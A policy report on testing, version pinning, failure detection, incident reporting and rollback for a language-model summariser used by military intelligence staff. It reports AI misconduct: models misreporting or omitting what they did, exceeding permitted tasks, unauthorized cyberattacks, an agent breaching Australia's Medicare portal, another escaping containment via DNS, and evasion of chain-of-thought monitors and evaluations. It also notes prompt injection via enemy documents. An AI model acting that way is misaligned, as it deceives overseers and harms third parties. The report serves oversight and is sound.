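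(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

A result this lopsided would come up by luck only about once in 600 tests, so the gain is probably real. But 30 tasks that worked in the old version fail in the new one. Failures like these, whether of a task or a safeguard, are called regressions.

Now suppose that 50 of the tasks are about chemical weapons and that all 30 regressions are among them:

| Mission | Tasks | Old version passes | New version passes |
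| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | 50 | 45 (90%) | 15 (30%) |
| Everything else | 950 | 855 (90%) | 915 (96%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 930 (93%) |

The supplier can truthfully advertise the result in the bottom row, even though the officer who follows chemical weapons has lost a usable tool. The staff will see this loss only if they label the tasks by mission and include enough tasks for each mission. If the test had only five chemical weapons tasks, the new version could fail all five and lower the average by only half a point.

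Some apparent regressions are only noise, because the model can give a different answer each time. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 18% of tasks (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In 1,000 tasks, that would look like about 90 fixes and 90 regressions. The staff should therefore first run the old version twice to see how much disagreement is normal. They can then repeat each of the 30 broken tasks ten times on each version. Checking the resulting 600 summaries would take 100 hours at ten minutes each, though the staff can stop early on a task that the new version fails every time.

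The staff should also keep a list of cases that any new version must pass, such as reports the model has summarized badly before. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar use of regression testing, to check that Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds.

Random errors are a problem here too. If the list has 200 cases and the model fails each one 0.5% of the time, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure. It makes more sense to run each case three times and count a case as a regression only if the model fails it at least twice.

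It would be sensible for the staff to accept a revision if it meets the contract's thresholds, has no confirmed regression on the must-pass list, and does not make any one mission much worse. They should decide how much worse is too much before they see the results. They might accept a two-point drop for routine logistics reports but no drop for chemical weapons reports. If the new version fails on only one mission, such as chemical weapons, they could keep the old version for that mission and use the new one for the rest. They would have to maintain two versions, but the chemical weapons reports would still get usable summaries.

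### The Astra releases

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a combined index of many benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both 6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, the summariser might be unable to open five reports because of their file format. If it didn't mention this, the summaries would look complete, and nobody could detect the problem from the index score.

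OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The fix makes sense for a public product, but stricter refusals could leave the staff with empty summaries of chemical weapons reports. The staff would have to rerun the must-pass list after such a fix, because repairing one regression can cause another.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had decided after internal tests not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first.

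Yet the same model had improved at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The improvement and the regression may be related. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a reduction in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A model that tries harder to finish a task is more useful, but it may also exceed a limit that its user set.

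OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping the release. But it made one decision for all its customers, whose needs differ. The summariser has no tools, so the intelligence staff would worry less about a tendency to exceed its permissions than about inaccurate reporting. A unit that lets a model send messages or change files would need to worry about both.

The supplier's test results may also conflict with those of outside testers. In September 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations and was more likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint. In OpenAI's own test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A buyer switching from Sol to Astra would have seen a serious regression in AISI's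 results and a large improvement in OpenAI's. Both results may be accurate, since a model can respect its limits in one situation and ignore them in another. The buyer would still have to test the change on its own work.

Paired tests can also overstate a new version's improvement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being evaluated, so some of its apparent improvement may disappear in live use. This is another reason to repeat shadow use when the weights change, even if the offline results are excellent.

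### Pinning a version, and how long a pin must last

Pinning a version means using it until the buyer chooses another. On hosted services, developers often offer one name that always points to the latest release and a dated name that always points to the same weights. The staff should use the dated name. The developer may still be able to change the filters or any instructions it adds, so the contract should pin those too, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

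A hosted pin lasts only until the retirement date, when the supplier stops running the version. To work out how late this date needs to be, the staff have to compare their testing time with the time between releases. GPT-6.1 Sol came out in late September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, about 49 days later. Testing a new version of the summariser before wide use takes about 55 days (25 for the offline tests and shadow use, and a month with the planners). If the staff tried to adopt every release, the next one would arrive before they had finished testing the last.

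Suppose the staff adopt every second release instead. The supplier releases version A on day 0, and it goes into wide use on day 55. The staff skip version B, start testing version C on day 98 and switch to it on day 153. They want to keep A available for another 90 days, until day 243, in case C performs poorly. The supplier therefore has to run each adopted version for about eight months after its release, by which time it may have released four newer ones.

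The retirement date should also depend on when the replacement arrives. Customers who expected GPT-6.1 Astra in October had to wait for GPT-6.2, which came nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If a contract had let the supplier retire the old version on 1 November, a buyer could have lost it before there was a successor to test. It would be safer to set the date by counting from the day the successor is available on the buyer's own network, which may be weeks after its public release.

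### The release record

Lugo and Davis found that Pentagon guidance lacks a clear requirement for a record linking each release to its data, weights, software and settings. For the summariser, this record could fit on two pages. It would contain:

- the supplier's exact name for the weights, and whatever the supplier will disclose about the training data, plus an exact list of any data that the headquarters used for fine-tuning
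- the full text of the system prompt, including anything that other software adds
- the filters, tools, permissions and other settings
- the test results for each mission, the approved uses, the person who accepted the version, and the version to return to if it fails

Most of these items need a fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file is altered. If the software calculates a fingerprint of the standing instructions every time the model runs, staff can compare it with the one in the record. This check would have revealed an update like Grok's on the first request, as long as the software calculated the fingerprint after all the instructions had been added. A supplier that adds hidden instructions on its own computers would have to provide that fingerprint itself.

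The buyer's staff usually can't calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights. An Anthropic official told a reporter that the company does not share its weights. The supplier can calculate the fingerprint and put it in each log entry, but the buyer has to trust the supplier to report it honestly.

The staff need this record even when the supplier provides its own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, safeguards and internal deployment, but it covers two models and is written for everyone who uses them, so it doesn't show which prompt the staff's summariser was using on a given day. With the record, the staff can tell whether a bad summary came from a revision or from unusual reports. They can also change one part at a time. If the supplier delivers new weights and a new prompt together, the staff can try the new weights with the old prompt to find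 out which caused a regression.

### When to update

The best argument for pinning a model version is that test results stay relevant. Users also learn what that version does badly. For example, analysts who know that it struggles with one allied report format will check its summaries of those reports more carefully. A new version may fix that weakness and introduce another that nobody knows about yet.

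But pinning also has drawbacks, since newer models are often better or cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol's hallucination rate on one test of factual knowledge was 54%, down from 60% for the version it replaced a week after release. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol then matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

Savings like these matter to a portal with more than a million users, but for the intelligence staff they are a poor reason to change a model that works. Suppose the staff's 300 reports contain 1,000 tokens each, and its 40 summaries 300 tokens each. At OpenAI's public prices, that would cost about $3.60 a night with GPT-6 Astra and $2.90 with GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting any tokens the models use to reason.

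Security is a much better reason to revise the model. A pinned version keeps the weaknesses that researchers and attackers have already found. A classified network makes them harder to exploit, but the summariser reads intercepted messages and captured documents, some of which an enemy wrote. An instruction hidden in one of these texts, such as to describe a certain unit as destroyed, can reach the model without anyone breaking into the network.

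The staff should therefore separate security fixes from other revisions. A supplier can often block a known attack with a filter, without changing the model's weights. The staff could install such a fix after a one-day test of 100 summaries, which takes three analysts about six hours. If the fix spoils one summary in 20, the test has a 99% chance of including at least one spoiled summary. It will usually miss a fault that appears in one summary out of 500, so the staff should run the longer tests while the fix is in use. During an active attack, they might install the fix first and test it the same day.

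If only new weights can fix the weakness, the choice is harder. Until they have tested the new weights, the staff could stop giving the model documents from outside sources and have analysts summarise them instead.

All other changes can wait for the normal tests. The Pentagon's 30-day rule favours faster updates, but the staff could probably comply by giving the test team the new version while the commander keeps the pinned one. Faster purchasing does not remove the need to test first. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency's chief AI officer as saying the agency can acquire new capabilities "in a matter of weeks, sometimes days", which is faster than the staff can test them.

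### When to reopen an authorization

An authorization to operate covers security, so an official should reopen it when a revision changes something the security decision relied on. Such changes include a connection to another network, more sensitive data, a new group of users, a tool that lets the model act, or the weakening of a filter the official had counted on to block attacks. A new sentence in the prompt that tells the model to keep reliability ratings needs a performance test but not a new security review.

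Decisions about new weights are harder. If every change of weights reopened the authorization for a review of three to six months, a buyer of a model that changes every seven weeks could never catch up. For a summariser that can only return text, the official could approve the computing environment and permissions once. The headquarters could then install new weights from the same supplier after its own tests and a short security check.

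When a model with tools gets new weights, the official should review its permissions, even if the list of permissions is the same as before. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what it was allowed to do. New weights can therefore raise the security risk without any change to the network.

The same applies if the authorization depends on monitoring. Some safeguards scan a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, for signs that it is about to misbehave. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some of OpenAI's tests. An official who had approved the older model partly because of such a monitor would have to check whether it still worked on the new one.

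Agencies also need to decide how a model returns to service after repair. GovCIO Media reports that Michelle Aten, the chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, wants the agency to monitor its agents continuously, pull any that behave abnormally, and redeploy them after rework. A reworked agent is a new version, so it should pass the must-pass list again before it returns. If the rework gave it different tools or wider permissions, the agency should also reopen the authorization.

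## Detecting and reporting failures

An agency can withdraw a faulty model only after someone notices the fault. With a language model this can take months, because wrong answers are usually as well written as right ones.

A purchased model fails when, in live use, it does not do the work the buyer accepted it for or exceeds the limits the buyer set. Failures also include cases where people trust good output too much, because this too harms the mission. A vulnerability is a weakness that could cause a failure but has not yet done so.

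The House of Representatives has proposed an incident reporting program for the Defense Department that draws a similar distinction. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the draft in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside its approved guardrails, or materially loses performance. Under this very broad definition, a summariser that only just meets its contract, with one critical error in 200, might generate an official incident every five days, because a summary without its reliability rating could foreseeably cause harm. The intelligence staff should log every such error, but it would make more sense to report up the chain only when the rate exceeds the threshold or somebody acts on a faulty summary.

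| Kind of failure | Example | Signal most likely to reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong output | A summary omits "unconfirmed, single source" | Sampled review |
| Unauthorized action | A model with tools opens files outside its task | Logs |
| Security breach | An outsider copies the night's reports or steals the weights | Supplier notice, outside testers and network monitoring |
| Loss of service | No summaries arrive by 05:30 | User reports |
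| Human over-reliance | Planners stop opening the original reports | Logs of what people open, and planted faults |

Users are very good at noticing when a service is down but poor at noticing when an answer leaves something out. The commander hasn't read the 300 reports, so he can't tell that a rating is missing. Users are also unlikely to notice an unauthorized action, because they see the finished answer but not the steps the model took to produce it.

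People who trust a model too much don't complain about it, because they are satisfied with it. But every summary links to its source reports, so the staff can count how often people follow the links. If the planners opened the reports behind 30 of 40 summaries in the first week and behind only four in the tenth, they may have begun to trust the model too much, or they may have learned which summaries need checking. Planting a few faults in the summaries would help the staff tell which.

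Notice from the supplier matters most for events on the supplier's own computers, which the buyer can't inspect. The supplier may also hear about a fault from another customer first. The Pentagon's templates allow 15 business days for a response, but that period starts only when the buyer complains, so it doesn't help when the buyer doesn't know about the problem.

### How long a rare failure stays hidden

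Suppose a department-wide portal handles 50,000 requests a day and one answer in 10,000 is seriously wrong, which makes five failures a day. If users report 1% of them, the portal's managers receive a genuine report every 20 days on average, after about 100 failures.

More generally, let *N* be the number of uses a day, *f* the failure rate and *u* the share of failures that users report. Let *s* be the share of outputs that reviewers check at random, and *c* the share of errors they catch when they check. Ignoring the few failures that both users and reviewers find, the average wait for the first detection is

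1 / (*N* × *f* × (*u* + *s* × *c*)).

If reviewers check 2% of outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them, *s* × *c* is 0.016. The average wait falls to 1 / (5 × 0.026), or just under eight days, during which about 38 failures occur. About one time in 20, the wait is more than three times the average, which means more than 60 days with user reports alone and more than 23 with the review.

But reviewing 2% of 50,000 daily outputs means checking 1,000 a day, which at ten minutes each takes 21 people working eight hours. Persuading users to report 2.6% of failures, up from 1%, would shorten the wait as much as this review does. Putting a report button next to each answer and replying promptly to everyone who uses it would probably cost far less than 21 reviewers.

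| Method | Average wait | Failures by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users report 0.2% of failures | 100 days | 500 |
| Users report 1% | 20 days | 100 |
| Users report 1%, and reviewers check a random 2% of outputs | 8 days | 38 |
| Users report 5% | 4 days | 20 |
| Users report 1%, and reviewers check the riskiest 2% of outputs | Half a day | 2 or 3 |

The last row assumes that half of all failures occur in the riskiest 2% of requests, such as those about chemical weapons. The same 1,000 checks a day then find the first failure within hours. But this works only if the managers have guessed correctly where the failures are, so they should keep some of the checks random.

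Frequent failures are much easier to catch. If a bad revision spoils one answer in 20, it causes 2,500 failures a day. Even if users report only 1% of them, about one report will arrive every hour. User reports are therefore a reasonable way to detect something like Grok's outburst, but a poor way to detect a rare omission.

The calculation also treats the first report as a detection, which is optimistic because users also report things that are not failures. If one request in 1,000 leads to a mistaken complaint, the managers get 50 of those a day, and someone has to pick out the first genuine report from roughly 1,000 mistaken ones.

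Random checks find errors slowly for the intelligence staff, who have only 40 summaries a day. If one summary in 200 has a critical error, and analysts check four a day and again catch 80% of the errors in them, finding the first would take about two months. But the automatic check for missing ratings can run on every summary the same night, so the analysts could look for other errors.

### Horizon and the users nobody believed

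A report is also useless if the institution that receives it assumes the user is wrong. Britain's Post Office did this for well over a decade. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu ran, in its branches. Horizon began to show shortfalls that sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, could not explain. Their contracts made them liable for losses, and the Post Office demanded the money.

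Many sub-postmasters called the helpline about shortfalls in Horizon's figures, and a number later recalled being told that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 people over such shortfalls, roughly one a week, and other prosecutors brought the total to more than 900. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in the software, and the Post Office resisted handing over the log when sub-postmasters sued. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament overturned the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found in 2025 that some Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the early version of the system made errors.

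Horizon was conventional software, and the Post Office had a financial interest in blaming its users that a military headquarters would not have. But an official acting in good faith could easily repeat part of the mistake. Suppose 20 users complain, and each complaint, judged separately, has a 90% chance of being user error. An official who closes them one at a time will blame the user every time and feel justified. If the complaints are independent, the chance that all 20 users are wrong is 12% (0.9^20), but the official can see this only by looking at the complaints together.

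English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters did not have the records they needed to provide that evidence. An analyst who thinks the summariser dropped a rating would also struggle to show it without the log of input reports, version and output.

Analysts may also keep quiet if they expect to be blamed. A planner who reports that he acted on a faulty summary will probably be asked why he didn't open the original report. It would help if staff recorded every complaint with the model version involved, reran the case, and had somebody outside the program office decide whether to close it. If people learn that nobody acts on their reports and the reporting rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, the first report on the 50,000-use portal would take 100 days to arrive.

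### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of slow reporting by a frontier AI company comes from Australia. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agency was not buying the system, so it had no contract with notice periods, logs or remedies to rely on.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. OpenAI had told an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to the Medicare statistics portal. There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through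 the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
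| 11 September | Services Australia staff see the email, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

(Most accounts date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. Counting from then to 10 September gives the usual figure of 84 days.)

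The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the non-public material consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But the flaw stayed open for 88 days, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

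About two thirds of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. It found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline could not have shortened this period, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

The other 29 days passed between OpenAI's record and its email. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone, but had since learned that it is better to tell people what it knows, even if the information is partial. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also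 agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

The Australian government was slow as well. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the breach, and that prime minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The portal went offline more than five days after OpenAI's email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. Services Australia had a record of missing deadlines. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit that found the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

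OpenAI chose a bad address, but a buyer can prevent that mistake by naming a duty officer in the contract, with a telephone number that somebody answers at night. A backup contact would be sensible too.

The Australian parliamentary committee first wrote to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that its early advice included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and immediately reviewing the protections on government data. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists among them independent evaluation and auditing, evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, and clear deadlines for incident reports.

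A separate rapid review within government made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted in November. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. The government plans to create a new regulator and require companies to report within a fixed time, but had not decided how long they would get. Legislation is due in 2027.

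### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. The bill would attach reporting duties to Pentagon contracts, though its main focus is security. Banks wants to stop adversaries from stealing models through people inside the AI companies, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

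The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), which draws on the published text, describes two tests for a covered company. The company must have or be seeking Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. An integrator that builds on a frontier model could therefore be covered. It is less clear how the bill would count the $200 million ceilings on the 2025 awards.

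Covered companies would have 72 hours to report anything that poses an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights. According to Vincent, they would also have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. The Vanguard USA's shorter summary mentions seven days only as the defense secretary's deadline for passing an urgent report to Congress, so it may have left out the companies' deadline. The companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate.

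If OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August and these deadlines had applied, a 72-hour report would have been due on 15 August and a seven-day report on 19 August. Even the longer deadline would have saved 22 days. But OpenAI would have reported to the Pentagon, and someone in Washington would have had to pass the report on to Australia. The seven days also start only when the company decides that the issue is material, and a company that is still "validating the facts" could argue that it has not decided yet.

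The bill would do little about the summariser's ordinary faults. If the model drops reliability ratings, the supplier might never consider the fault reportable, because the model has not leaked or evaded a safeguard. The staff would still need their own threshold and checks.

In October the bill was with the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it still had to pass both chambers before taking effect. If it did, the defense secretary would have another 180 days to write the regulations. A version may instead pass as part of the unfinished defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's proposed reporting duty as part of that act but does not identify a section. In June, Ronny Jackson, a Republican congressman, proposed a much weaker House amendment. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would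 have the secretary issue voluntary guidance for companies on insider threats.

In July, the House passed the incident program described above as part of its defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The program is much better suited to reporting wrong output than the Senate bill, because it covers lost performance and would take reports from service members and civilian staff as well as companies.

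### Whether strict duties discourage disclosure

Critics of such duties argue that companies will disclose less if disclosure gets them into trouble. Wiley Rein, whose clients include contractors, suggests that AI companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if every vulnerability in them becomes reportable. That would make it harder for the intelligence staff to test new versions before release, as they would like to do.

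A simple comparison helps show when the objection holds. Suppose a company has found an incident. Reporting it costs the company *P* in penalties, publicity and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a chance *d* that somebody else finds out, and the company then pays *H*. A company that cares only about money will report if

*P* < *d* × *H*.

If outsiders would find only one concealed incident in 20, a company caught hiding one has to lose more than 20 times what it would have lost by reporting it. If they would find half, it has to lose more than twice as much. The Medicare breach is at the low-detection end of this range, since Kwon admitted that Australia might never have noticed it. Raising the penalty for the breach itself makes companies less likely to report, because it increases *P*. Lowering *P* for companies that report on time, or raising *d* through logs and outside evaluators,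 makes an honest report more likely.

The objection is stronger for incidents that nobody has found yet. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid the duty by not looking. OpenAI's search was voluntary, as far as outsiders can tell. The company said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. A competitor that saw this could decide to keep fewer logs.

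A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to look for failures. The contract could require the supplier to scan its agents' logs every month for actions the agents weren't permitted to take, and to keep the logs long enough for an outsider to repeat the scan. Embedded evaluators like those the Australian committee wants would serve the same purpose, and could also see whether the supplier had stopped looking.

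Most recent proposals try to protect those who report. The Australian committee would stop regulators from using information in mandatory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. Under the House program, nobody who reports in good faith would suffer adverse contract action because of the report alone. Wiley Rein points out that the word "alone" weakens this protection, because an agency could usually find another reason. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

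Companies also say they need time to get the facts right, and a rushed report may well be wrong. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act sensibly allows for this by letting developers supplement their initial report later. The initial report would be due to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about ten hours, down from two and a half years. If that is roughly right, the owner of a vulnerable website needs a brief warning long before the full analysis.

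The objection is therefore a good reason not to punish companies for the faults they report, but a weak one for leaving reporting voluntary. OpenAI had no duty to tell Australia and took 29 days to do so. This is only one case, but a company under less scrutiny might have taken longer or said nothing.

The intelligence staff could write the same bargain into its own contract. The supplier would call the duty officer within 24 hours of finding a failure that might affect the summaries, and would give the version, the symptom and whether the failure was still happening. It would send a full account within seven days. A failure reported on time would not count towards the two that let the headquarters leave the contract, but the headquarters could leave at once if the supplier concealed one.

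## Rolling back to an earlier version or to manual work

When the intelligence staff know that a version is failing, they can stop using it in several ways, and people often call all of them "rollback". In a rollback, the staff return to an earlier version that is known to work. In a fallback, they continue the work with another model, older software or people. In a suspension, they stop using the model without replacing it. In a supplier replacement, they move the work to another company's model, as the Pentagon had to when it replaced Claude, and then have to test the new model from the start. Termination ends the contract, which may happen long after the staff have stopped using the model.

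The right to suspend an AI system does not include the right to return to an earlier version. GSA's standard clause, for example, allows suspension but does not guarantee that the old version will be available.

### What must exist beforehand

A rollback depends on preparations that cost little before a switch and may be impossible after it. The staff need:

- the complete old version, with the prompt, filters and settings from its release record as well as the weights
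- the right to run it, and enough hardware to do so while the new version is still installed
- data and prompts that fit it, because old weights with a prompt rewritten for the new version make a combination that nobody has tested
- an authorization to operate that still covers it
- analysts who can still write the summaries, for mornings when the staff trust neither version
- a named person who may order the rollback, at night too, without asking the office that bought the new version

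On a hosted service, the supplier controls the first two. The staff can check the whole list by switching to the old version on a quiet night and seeing whether the summaries arrive by 05:30.

### GPT-4o, Phoenix and SoKAT

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after an update made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

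The Sunday night change was a revision rather than a rollback, because it combined the new weights with an emergency prompt. OpenAI can't have had long to test that combination, but it was still a sensible way to reduce the harm for a day or two.

No customer could have restored the old version, because OpenAI held it. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so a customer whose answers got worse that weekend would not have known there was an update to roll back.

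Canada's government had no way to roll back Phoenix, its pay system for federal employees. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), starting in 2012 the government eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions in 46 departments and moved their work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with about 550 staff. Also in 2012, IBM estimated that the software would cost C$274 million to build, but the budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed functions, cut back testing and cancelled a pilot with one department rather than ask for more money.

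Canada's Phoenix pay system, which paid about 290,000 people, went live in two waves in February and April 2016. According to the Auditor General's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the responsible department took four months to recognise that the problems were serious. By then the government had closed the old system, and most of the people who knew how to do the work by hand had left or taken other jobs. In June 2017, unresolved errors totalled more than C$520 million, with C$228 million owed to employees and the rest overpaid to them. The department expected repairs to cost C$540 million over three years, which the Auditor General thought was too low. The government had hoped to save C$70 million a year, so even the department's estimate equals nearly eight years of expected savings.

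Payroll is harder to roll back than summaries because each payday depends on earlier ones. After four months, the old payroll system would have lacked every hiring, promotion and resignation since the launch. The summariser starts afresh with each night's reports, so the old version can take over the next day without any record of the previous day's work. But a model that updates a database or keeps notes for itself is more like Phoenix. Losing experienced staff would hurt the headquarters as much as it hurt payroll, because new analysts can't learn the job in a morning.

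It was much easier for the US Department of Veterans Affairs to withdraw SoKAT, its tool for spotting suicidal thoughts in survey responses, in January 2023. GAO records that the department retired the tool before it entered production. The department therefore did not have to restore an earlier tool or retrain anyone, so this was, strictly speaking, a cancelled purchase rather than a rollback. The intelligence staff can withdraw just as easily during shadow use, because the analysts are still writing the real summaries.

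### A pause that the supplier chose

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how a supplier stopped its own models in September 2026. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the controls meant to keep it off the live internet. It sent questions to an outside chatbot through the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numbers. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

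Inference is the ordinary running of a model to get answers, so a government customer whose model searched files or ran code could have read the announcement and expected to lose its service.

The Defense Department probably did not lose access to ChatGPT during the pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal research model. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's description of the end of the pause, which referred to reinforcement learning and "internal inference". An earlier pause, after the attack on Hugging Face, had also covered inference in OpenAI's research clusters. ChatGPT had joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal three weeks before the September incident, and neither OpenAI nor the department appears to have reported an interruption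 there. An interruption is still possible, because the announcement did not expressly exempt customers and the department has not disclosed which model its ChatGPT runs on.

OpenAI ended its pause in frontier AI training on 1 October, though it will not resume training the model that escaped. It had used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the public announcement to 23 October, three weeks after the restart. It also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

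OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A future pause might well extend to customers. If an 11-day pause had stopped the summariser, the analysts would have had to write 440 summaries themselves, which would have taken 220 hours at half an hour each.

If the supplier pauses a system for safety reasons, the contract should require it to call the duty officer at once, list the versions and functions it is stopping, and keep serving an older version, or the current version without tools, if it is safe to do so. Fining the supplier for a genuine safety pause would be unwise, because it could make the supplier less willing to stop.

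### A rollback plan for the summariser

Time is the main difficulty for the intelligence staff. The summariser starts at 03:30 and takes about 100 minutes. If the staff find a fault when it finishes at 05:10, redoing the work with the old version will take until 06:50, after the commander's 05:30 deadline.

The simplest solution is to run both versions every night for the first 90 days after a switch. With GPT-6 Astra, the second set of summaries would cost about $3.60 a night, or about $324 in total, excluding any reasoning tokens. On a classified network, the headquarters would need enough hardware to run two models at once, which could cost far more.

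With the second set ready, the plan could look like this:

| Trigger | Response | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two summaries in one night with missing or altered reliability ratings | Brief the commander from the old version's summaries | 05:30 that morning |
| Three in one night, or 12 in 30 nights | Roll back until the new version passes the offline tests again | 30 minutes after the alert, unless somebody shows that it is false |
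| Somebody acts on a faulty summary | Roll back, then trace other summaries with the same fault | Rollback at once; urgent tracing within two hours |
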